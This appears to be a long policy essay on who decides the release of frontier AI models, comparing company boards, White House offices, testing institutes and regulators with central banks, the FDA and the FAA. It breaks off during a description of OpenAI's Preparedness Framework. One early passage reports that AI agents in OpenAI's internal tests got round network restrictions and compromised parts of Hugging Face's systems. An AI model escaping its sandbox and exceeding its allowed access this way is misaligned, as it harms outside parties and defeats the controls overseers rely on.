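# Who Decides on Releasing Frontier AI: Small Executive and Expert Bodies, Legislatures and the Public

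## Release decisions and the bodies that take them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Release decisions determine whether to deploy a model, who may use it, whether to delay it and whether to withdraw it. Small groups make almost all of these decisions: company directors and executives, a cabinet secretary, a few White House officials, sometimes a regulator. How far can such a small group decide on a frontier model without the legislature or the public being able to change the decision, and what are the drawbacks?

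In June 2026 OpenAI previewed a new family of models, GPT-5.6, to the federal government. According to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), the company then opened the models only to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and it told the government who those partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not want such rollouts to become the long-term solution. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE, warned of a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. Defenders of this approach usually argue that release decisions need speed, expertise and secrecy, and that legislatures are badly placed to supply all three at once.

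### The stages of release

Most frontier models are released in stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, reports that seven developers described the stages of their releases. Google described moving from internal testing to trusted outside testers and then to a small portion of users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had earlier set out six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems all of whose components anyone can download. Five points matter to the question of who decides: internal use, access for selected partners, general access, open publication and withdrawal.

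A frontier model is first used inside the company that built it, often before the public has heard of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this stage as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, where it already does real work. Employees often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may let it run code or start training runs. The company can switch the system off at any time, so the step is fully reversible in principle, but it is less so in practice because models in internal use help to build the next models and their failures can affect outside systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of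 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without any decision to release the agents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of internal use as limited, though new rules in California, New York and the European Union require private periodic reports.

Staged release means giving a model to chosen users first and widening access later. Organisations that receive it before the public are called trusted partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous for the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government could test it. Until that summer, the companies chose their own partners. In July, CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating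 access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies got access. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

A developer can revoke a partner's access as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. If partners download the model, Solaiman points out, the developer can no longer reliably control who has it, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor them all. Even after access is revoked, a partner keeps the head start it gained over its competitors.

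General access opens the model to anyone who registers or pays, usually through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query the model. The developer can still withdraw a model it runs on its own machines. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for more than two weeks. Withdrawal is also a release decision, and it is costly for businesses built on the model. HSF Kramer mentions a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access.

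Open publication differs in kind from other releases because it hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Whoever has them can run the model without its maker. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. The developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access or push out a repair that everybody must install, and a user with the right skills can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need a great deal of computing power, so at the frontier the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They also credit open weights with benefits, including outside scrutiny. They conclude that warning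 thresholds in pre-release tests should be lower for open models because the release cannot be reversed.

How long a developer can reconsider a release after announcing it varies widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares several releases. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out with their weights on the day they were announced. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and could still have changed its mind until it published the weights eleven days later. A leak can also take the choice away from the developer. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked twelve days after its hosted release began.

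A US body's authority over releases is also limited by territory. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, did not go through any American laboratory's release process. A US body, however independent of Congress, has no say over weights that a Chinese company has published.

### Who decides

Six kinds of body had a role in release decisions in late 2026. "Testing institutes" in the table are government bodies that evaluate AI models, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US centre that the government has since renamed CAISSI.

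| Body | Rough size | Who appoints it | Block or advise? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or safety committee | Usually a dozen directors or fewer; committees are smaller | Shareholders; at some companies a trust or foundation | Can block its own company's releases | Investors, and courts under company law |
| US Commerce Department | The secretary and an export-control bureau of several hundred staff | The president, with the Senate's consent for senior posts | Can block access by foreign nationals through export controls | The president; Congress and the courts more distantly |
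| White House offices | A few senior advisers, plus an interagency task force | The president; the Senate confirms some | No formal power to block; requests limits and helps to choose partners | The president |
| Testing institutes | US: $10 million a year; UK: about eight times that | Ministers and senior officials | Advise | US: the commerce secretary, and informally the White House; UK: ministers |
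| European Commission | 27 commissioners, with a specialist AI Office under them | National governments nominate, the European Parliament approves | Can restrict or recall a model under the EU's AI Act | The European Parliament and the EU courts |
| State regulators (California, New York) | Small units within existing offices | Governors; voters elect the attorneys general | Collect reports and seek fines; do not approve releases | State legislatures, courts and voters |

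The interagency task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates and makes recommendations. President Trump announced it in October 2026, and "super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as chair, three vice chairs, and the vice president among the members. The force has 120 days to send the president a report, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations while preparing it.

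The testing institutes see models early and in unusual depth but have little power over their release. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen, and that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can only report what it finds. The Commerce Department can stop foreign access, and does so under export-control law, which the government used mainly for chips and computing hardware until 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the outside evaluators and watchdogs that most laboratories deal with can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything".

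The White House also has more influence over releases than its formal powers suggest. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review of unreleased models and expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. OpenAI still limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. According to HSF Kramer, a company that declines a voluntary request knows that an export-control order may follow. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further, calling the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems right about the incentives, but a request is still easier to refuse than an order, and companies' conduct in one tense summer is weak evidence of how much easier.

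Delegation means that a legislature or electorate transfers a decision to a body it does not direct day by day. Powerful agencies usually originate this way, but in the United States most of this delegation is missing. Congress has passed no law giving anyone the power to decide whether frontier models are released. Companies decide because they own the models, and federal officials act, in HSF Kramer's account, through older legal powers and informal coordination. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Super Intelligence Force had no congressional authorisation behind a durable strategy. California, New York and the European Union did legislate. Kwon and Casper's comparison shows that the state laws are modest, requiring developers to send confidential summaries of risk but providing no independent means of checking them.

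### Insulated from whom?

Insulation means rules or practices that keep outsiders from changing a body's decision or punishing the body for it. The term is useful only when it is clear which outsiders a body is insulated from.

The US commerce secretary can use an "is-informed" letter to notify a single company that a specified export now needs a licence, and no congressional committee has to agree. This power gives him considerable insulation from Congress but none from the president, who can dismiss him at will.

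The American testing centre is weaker still. It lacks permanent legal standing, and a director appointed in spring 2026 lasted four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and attention. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so the public sees less of its work while the president's staff sees more. Less public scrutiny does not protect the centre from White House influence.

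Voters cannot remove a company's directors, and no legislature sets its launch dates, but investors can influence its board. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion over eleven months, and they argue that capital committed on that scale "bets on speed". A board under such commitments may have little freedom to delay a product, even if it is completely free from control by Congress.

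Secrecy can protect a policy from public challenge, much as a legal barrier would. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Citizens are free to object to the framework, but they do not know what it contains.

### Legitimacy and accountability

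Whether insulation is worth having depends on what makes a decision acceptable to the people it affects. Political scientist Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book on the European Union, distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the say of those governed, as when California's elected legislature voted for SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Output legitimacy comes from good results. Mythos reportedly found security flaws that human researchers had missed for decades, and if its restricted release let defenders repair them first, that counts in favour of whoever restricted it. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open procedure between input and output. A small example is the six-week public comment period that Microsoft's AI division opened in September 2026 on a draft code of conduct for its models.

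Insulating a body from the legislature or the public reduces its input legitimacy almost by definition. Its legitimacy then has to rest on its results and its procedures. Results are hard to judge when a model is withheld, because a model that would have done great harm looks much the same as one that would have done none, so procedure matters more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a demanding test from political theory, under which a legitimate decision rests on reasons that the people bound by it can examine and could accept. A decision made on classified grounds has trouble meeting that test, however well it turns out.

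Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. In Mark Bovens's account, which Rost adopts, it is a duty to inform and answer to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. Each part has a counterpart in AI:

- **Information.** Developers that fall under California's law send the state quarterly summaries of their internal use of models.
- **Debate.** In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American testing centre no longer published its reports.
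- **Consequences.** The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw its authorisation of a medical device that runs on AI.

Rost finds all three parts working together in the regulation of AI medical devices, though he notes that the rating is one analyst's judgement. For frontier models, the parts tend to appear separately. The testing centre's director faced a consequence when he lost his post within days, but without a public hearing first. California receives information but has no power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "answerability" for a duty to explain that carries no further consequences. They say that when a company records who made each decision, naming the person serves no real purpose if the record cannot change anything.

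The stage of release affects this last part more than the others. While a model runs on its developer's servers, a forum that finds a decision wrong may be able to have it reversed. Once the weights are public, the forum can still fine the company or demand a resignation, but the model stays in circulation.

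## The case for insulated bodies and their record in other fields

Democracies already leave some important decisions to officials whom voters cannot dismiss. Central bankers set interest rates, drug regulators decide which medicines go on sale, and aviation regulators certify aircraft. People who want a similar body for frontier models usually have one of these in mind, most often the central bank. But the argument for independent central banks is narrower than it looks, and a body that is independent in law may not be independent in practice. Regulators with real legal powers have sometimes given in to a president or to the industry they oversaw.

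### Four reasons to delegate

Economists have worked out one reason for insulating a body from politics, commitment, in far more detail than the others. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available action at every moment than by sticking to a rule. This holds even when everybody agrees on the goal and officials correctly predict the effects of their actions, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

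Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. Even if the government announces that it will never build levees, people who understand its incentives build houses anyway, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

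Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, extended the argument from monetary policy to regulation. Elected governments hold office for a few years and cannot bind their successors, so others have reason to doubt their promises. A company that has built a power network cannot move it elsewhere, and politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies foresee this and invest too little. Majone cites economic historians who use this problem to explain why nearly thirty American states took utility regulation away from cities and gave it to state commissions between 1907 and 1922. An independent regulator can therefore protect the regulated company as well as the public. An AI developer that has spent heavily on a model might want such protection against a minister who can order the model off the market.

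Expertise comes up more often in debates about AI, but it is a weaker reason. Majone describes an older view that politicians hand policy to specialists because they lack the knowledge to design it in detail. He replies that legislators write extremely detailed tax law and can hire experts when they need them. Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes the same objection in *Unelected Power*. He calls expertise necessary but not sufficient, since an independent body could publicly advise a politician who then decides. The American and British testing institutes already work roughly this way. Lay people can weigh technical advice too, as a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Frontier models are hard to judge, which is a good reason to pay for excellent advisers, but giving those advisers the decision requires a further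 argument.

*The Politics of Monetary Policy* (Alesina and Stella, 2010) summarises work by Alesina and Guido Tabellini that compares the incentives of politicians, who need only satisfy a majority of voters, with those of career officials, who want to look capable to future employers. When a task is technical and outsiders cannot tell effort from talent, the official has more reason to work hard. Politicians prefer to keep decisions that move money between groups, because they use those decisions to build coalitions. The argument for officials depends on future employers rewarding good public service, which is less certain when the most likely employer is an AI laboratory.

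The third reason is speed. Majone describes how legislators find it harder to agree as a law becomes more specific and it becomes clearer who will gain and who will lose. In an emergency, the delay can itself be dangerous. Alesina and Stella recall the financial crisis of 2008, when the US Federal Reserve had to ask Congress for wider powers while markets were falling. One reading is that the delay and the alarming testimony needed to win those powers made the panic worse. Another is that the Federal Reserve was spending taxpayers' money and their representatives were entitled to a say. Tucker proposes settling the procedure in advance. Legislators would specify who may extend an agency's powers in a disaster, and the agency would consult elected politicians before using existing powers in ways nobody had imagined. Speed does not require a single decision-maker. In one survey that Alesina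 and Stella cite, 79 of 88 central banks set policy by committee, and in experiments by Alan Blinder and John Morgan, groups decided at least as fast as individuals.

Bank supervision is the usual example in the case for secrecy. Supervisors see a bank's confidential accounts, and publishing a weakness could start the run they want to prevent. Test results for a frontier model raise a similar worry if they show an attacker what the model can do. Tucker, however, treats secrecy as a problem for delegation. If supervisors publish nothing about the state of a bank, legislators cannot judge the supervision until the bank fails, and he calls this a "trust us" regime that democratic values do not support. Secrecy is a reason to limit how many people see the information, but those people can include elected members.

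Politicians also delegate to avoid blame, so the existence of an insulated body is weak evidence that it was needed. Majone reports Morris Fiorina's argument that legislators delegate decisions to disguise their own responsibility for the consequences, and Alesina and Stella note that an independent central bank makes a convenient scapegoat.

### The commitment model

The standard model of commitment concerns inflation. The version here follows Alesina and Stella's survey with slightly different notation. Let p be inflation, pᵉ the inflation the public expects, y output relative to its natural level, and e a shock that averages zero. Output rises when inflation is higher than people expected:

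y = p − pᵉ + e

Society's loss depends on inflation and on how far output falls short of a target k:

L = p² + a(y − k)²

The weight *a* measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation. The target *k* is above zero because taxes and other distortions hold output below the level society would like, and this gap creates the temptation to inflate.

The order of events matters. The public forms its expectations first, for example by signing wage contracts. The shock then arrives, and the policymaker chooses inflation last. With pᵉ and e already fixed, the policymaker minimises L by setting its derivative to zero:

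p + a(p − pᵉ + e − k) = 0, which gives p = a(pᵉ + k − e)/(1 + a)

The public understands this and expects the average result. Since e averages zero, pᵉ = a(pᵉ + k)/(1 + a), and so pᵉ = ak. Putting that back into the equation gives

p = ak − [a/(1 + a)]e and y = e/(1 + a)

The term ak is extra inflation with no benefit, because everybody expects it and so it doesn't raise average output. The second term is useful because it cushions the economy against shocks. Ideally, the policymaker would promise p = −[a/(1 + a)]e, which keeps the second term and drops the first. But once the public believed the promise, the policymaker would gain by breaking it.

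Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed to appoint somebody whose priorities differ from society's. His central banker puts more weight on inflation than society does, though not unlimited weight. In the notation above, the delegate acts on a weight d that is smaller than a, while society goes on judging the outcome by a. If the shock has variance v, society's expected loss is

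d²k² + ak² + (d² + a)v/(1 + d)²

With a = 1, k = 2 and v = 1, the results are as follows.

| Who sets inflation | Weight on output | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government, free to choose each time | 1 | 2 | 8.50 |
| Delegate who cares somewhat about output | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.93 |
| Delegate who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Ideal promise, if someone could enforce it | 1 | 0 | 4.50 |

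A delegate who only partly departs from society's priorities does better than one who shares them fully or one who cares only about inflation. The margin over the inflation-only delegate is just 0.07, and even the best weight, about 0.14, reduces the loss only to 4.86. Most of the gain in this example comes from removing the temptation.

When shocks are large, a rigid mandate can do more harm than the temptation it is meant to remove. With a variance of 9 instead of 1, the elected government's loss is 12.50, the inflation-only delegate's is 13.00 and the moderate delegate's is 10.37. Alesina and Stella show that, in general, an unconstrained government does better than a rigid promise of zero inflation when the variance v is greater than k²(1 + a), which is 8 here.

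The delegate also needs protection from dismissal. After a bad shock the government would like more inflation than the delegate will allow, and if it can replace the delegate, the public will expect it to. Alesina and Stella describe Susanne Lohmann's refinement from 1992, in which the government can override the central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker follows a stricter policy in normal times but gives way in an extreme crisis, knowing that the government would otherwise step in. This is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as a crisis, often while it is still unfolding.

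Reputation might make a promise of low inflation credible without a delegate. If the public responds to a broken promise by expecting high inflation in the next period, a policymaker who cares enough about that period will keep the promise. In the example above, with no shocks, the policymaker must give the next period at least half as much weight as the present one. But an approaching election makes a politician care less about the future, and the public must also be able to tell a broken promise from bad luck. These difficulties explain the appeal of the economist Lawrence Summers's remark that institutions can "do the work of rules", which Tucker (2020) quotes at the start of *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*.

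### From inflation to release decisions

Early release is the counterpart of surprise inflation. A developer or government promises that no model above a certain level of danger will be released without adequate safeguards. Once the model is finished, the money has been spent and a rival is about to launch, holding back looks expensive. Rivals who expect the promise to be broken will hurry too. The computing contracts that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe add to the pressure. An outside body whose members have steady priorities and secure jobs could keep to the original standard when the company would not.

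The flood plain may be a better parallel for AI release than inflation. Once businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it hurts them, as it did when Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026. A developer that expects officials to avoid causing that harm has a reason to release first and deal with objections later. This suggests that someone who is not committed to the launch should decide before release.

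The rest of the monetary argument applies less well to AI releases. Surprise inflation brings no benefit on average, so society loses nothing by preventing it. Early release brings revenue, useful work and sometimes the repair of old security flaws. A strict delegate prevents some of those benefits along with the harm, and the gap between 8.50 and 4.93 doesn't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

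Frontier AI also lacks an agreed, measured target. Statistical offices publish inflation every month, and people who disagree about interest rates can accept the same figure. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger of a model, let alone for danger weighed against benefit. The worked example had a known value for society's priorities, so it was easy to choose a slightly stricter delegate. With frontier AI, people disagree about whether the loss should include cyberattacks, lost jobs, restrictions on expression or the power of a few companies. Kydland and Prescott assumed an agreed social objective. Without one, delegation leaves the dispute to whoever appoints the delegate.

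A central bank that lets inflation rise too far can raise interest rates the next year, whereas publishing a model's weights is irreversible. This makes the power to refuse a release beforehand more valuable, but it also makes concern for reputation a weaker check, because that check works only if later decisions still matter. It also limits the trial and error by which democracies usually improve their policies. If a model stays on the developer's servers, a mistaken release is easier to correct, more like a missed inflation target, so the case for a strict gatekeeper is weaker.

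### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Tucker defines an independent agency by three attributes: control over its policy instruments, job security for its policymakers, and a budget that politicians do not renew every year. He excludes even the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because Congress sets its budget annually. The American testing centre has none of the three attributes.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven conditions from Tucker's book that an agency's task should meet before a legislature grants the agency this much independence. The conditions are meant to be applied after wide public debate. They are a response to Tucker's concern, set out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, that voters cannot remove unelected governors and courts cannot make up for that.

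1. **The goal can be specified.** "Keep frontier AI safe" is no clearer than the mandates Tucker criticises, such as the US communications regulator's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". A legislature could write something narrower, for instance that models with a stated level of cyber capability stay with trusted partners for a stated period. The federal test for covered frontier models, the category that the US government singles out for voluntary review, does measure cyber capability. But the test is classified, so the public cannot debate it.

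2. **Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost.** The possible cost is large enough. The preferences are not settled: the European Union has legislated for recalls, and Congress has not legislated on releases at all.

3. **There is a problem of credible commitment.** Release decisions meet this condition better than any of the others, for the reasons given above. Tucker warns, however, that most of government has trouble keeping its promises. If that were enough, legislatures would have very little left to decide.

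4. **The instruments are expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.** Outside experts exist, though many depend on developers for access or income. Delaying a hosted American model works, at least for a while, but does nothing about open foreign models. This shortfall need not be fatal: Money and Banking finds the Federal Reserve's newer tools for financial stability unproven too, and still favours its independence.

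5. **The agency will not make big choices about distribution, values or political power.** This is the hardest condition for frontier AI to meet. Choosing trusted partners gives some companies a head start over others, and a long restriction determines who may use a powerful technology. Tucker regards the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a case of too much delegation, and consumer lending is a tamer subject than this one.

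6. **The legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether the whole arrangement works.** Legislators can compare a central bank's inflation record with its target. A model that nobody releases leaves no such record, and secret test results hide even the reasoning. Giving a committee access to the secrets would help, though it would also create a second small group that the public has to trust.

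7. **Society can bestow the esteem that keeps officials loyal to the goal.** Central bankers care what other economists think of them. Officials who judge AI models may care more about what their next employer thinks. The evidence for that kind of influence is mixed even in banking. Outside members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee began to vote for lower rates than insiders after about a year, but the researchers whom Alesina and Stella cite rejected career ambition as the explanation.

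Under Tucker's scheme, a task that cannot meet the conditions stays under political control. A general power over frontier releases seems to belong there for now, mainly because its goal is unclear, preferences are unsettled and its use involves choices about who gains. A narrower task could meet the conditions. For example, a legislature might set a threshold of cyber capability and let an independent body decide whether a given model crosses it. Alesina and Stella are sceptical of this sort of division in monetary policy. They argue that a body that controls only the instruments is hardly independent if politicians can change the goal at will. Writing the threshold into a statute would answer part of the objection, since amending a law is slower and more public than putting informal pressure on an official.

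### The central-bank record

The most cited evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries using indices of independence built mainly from the banks' statutes. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Independence appeared to lower inflation with little effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

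Sixteen countries is a small sample, and later researchers tested the link in several ways. According to Alesina and Stella, Campillo and Miron (1997) added characteristics such as openness to trade and political stability, and found that these explained inflation much better than independence did. Oatley (1999) also saw the link disappear after adding other controls. Brumm (2000) replied that errors in measuring independence had distorted such results, and found a strong link again after allowing for them. When Crowe and Meade (2007) applied the legal measures to data from 2000 to 2004, they found no meaningful relationship. By then there was less variation between countries to study. The average score on the index they used was 0.3 in the 1980s, when 38 percent of central banks scored above 0.4. By 2003, 85 percent did, and inflation had fallen in most places.

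The link between central bank independence and lower inflation has held up, though it is weaker and more conditional than the early charts implied. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found significant publication bias, meaning that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published, but an effect remained after they corrected for it. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015) combined 282 estimates and found the same negative relationship in former communist countries and elsewhere.

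Central bank independence may not itself cause low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries whose voters and financial firms already disliked inflation were the ones that chose independent central banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists a similar criticism, that independence may be only the proximate reason for low inflation. Statistical attempts to isolate its effect have given conflicting results. Alesina and Stella still think independence can help a country where opposition to inflation exists but is not yet strong enough. Similarly, a body set up to restrain AI releases may work best where the public already agrees on restraint, which is where it is least needed.

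Statutes are also an unreliable measure of how independent central banks are in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) therefore counted how often governments replaced their central-bank governors and asked specialists how the banks behaved. They found a wider gap between law and practice in developing countries than in industrial ones. They also found that independence was associated with price stability from 1960 to 1980 only in industrial countries.

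Even a secure central bank comes under political pressure. President Reagan publicly backed Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman known for his hard line on inflation, and reappointed him in 1983, but his team had also pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, argue that both actions help a politician seeking re-election. A strict central banker makes a mediocre incumbent look safer than an unknown challenger, while a little unexpected inflation just before the vote makes the incumbent look competent. In their data on 20 developed countries from 1980 to 1998, a one-standard-deviation stronger price-stability mandate was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election, though they do not claim to have shown causation. If they are right, central-bank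 independence lasts partly because it helps incumbents. There is no evidence yet that a strict body judging AI releases would help a president in the same way.

### Drug approval under pressure in 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market until it has seen evidence, so it resembles a release authority more closely than a central bank does. It has little legal independence, because it is part of the health department and the president can dismiss its commissioner. In practice, its independence has depended on the habit of leaving scientific judgments to its staff. Two decisions in 2020 tested that habit, with opposite results.

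In March 2020 President Trump repeatedly promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of federal stocks of the drug for certain hospital patients, on thin evidence. Rick Bright, who led the federal agency that had requested the authorisation, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political superiors had pressed for wide access to the drug. On 5 June the organisers of a large British trial announced that the drug did not help hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, concluding that the drug was unlikely to be effective and that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

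That autumn the FDA drafted guidance for companies seeking emergency authorisation of a vaccine. It asked them to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The White House delayed the guidance. On 6 October the FDA included the criteria in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job". The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

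The FDA's legal position was the same in March and in October, but in the autumn it had written criteria and a public advisory committee. The manufacturers also had their own reasons to avoid a rushed approval, and nine of them had publicly promised in September to wait for proper evidence. Two episodes are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. The stricter standard also had a downside, because COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans every week while the companies collected data. But openness seems to have protected the FDA's scientists better than their place in the government did, which weakens the case for an AI body that is both insulated and secret.

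### Aviation safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

The head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a five-year term, which is meant to give some distance from politics, but the agency's trouble with the 737 MAX came from industry. Federal law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees, who remain on the company's payroll, to carry out many safety checks on the agency's behalf. The company knows its aircraft best, and delegating is faster because the agency cannot inspect everything itself.

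The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The final report of the House transportation committee's majority staff, in September 2020, described Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA but did not pass on important information, and FAA managers who overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

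After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a House hearing. Congress shared responsibility for the failure. It had expanded the use of company employees to certify aircraft a few weeks before the first crash, and it tightened the rules only in December 2020.

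Frontier developers do much of the testing of their own models, and government institutes rely on them for access to the models. A testing body could be free of the president's control and still depend on the companies for information, staff and its sense of what is normal.

### A legislature inside a secret field

For three decades, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy showed that legislators can handle secret and highly technical material. Congress created it through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear programme. The committee's nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the commission, with their own staff and access to classified information. The commission had a legal duty to keep them "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, this one could send bills to both chambers.

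The committee could also force the commission to disclose more. In 1956 the commission permitted construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers doubted that there was enough evidence that the reactor could operate safely. The commission did not publish their report. The following year Congress established the advisers' committee by law, required it to publish its reports on reactor licences, and required public hearings. The same law limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

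The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted nuclear power to grow, and it often pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to move faster. *Government of the Atom* (1963), by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, described a committee that had taken on much of the executive's role. Congress split the commission in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation, and it abolished the joint committee in 1977. The committee had given only eighteen elected members access to secret information. The rest of Congress could vote on its bills but had little information of their own to argue against them.

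## Company boards and safety committees

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing, but no committee of Congress has a similar standing right over an AI company. When OpenAI or Anthropic considers releasing a frontier model, its staff follow a written procedure that the company designed, runs and can rewrite.

### How OpenAI decides

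OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI wrote these thresholds with very large harms in mind, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

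A new frontier model goes through five steps:

1. **Tests.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, and compare its scores with levels that OpenAI set in advance. They can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
2. **Comparison with the threshold.** The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, receives the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It weighs all the evidence, so a score alone does not settle the matter.
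3. **Recommendation.** If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or finds the safeguards insufficient.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive, or somebody he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
5. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse the decision.

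The Safety Advisory Group has limited power. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Executives can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, but no outsider has to agree with any of its judgements.

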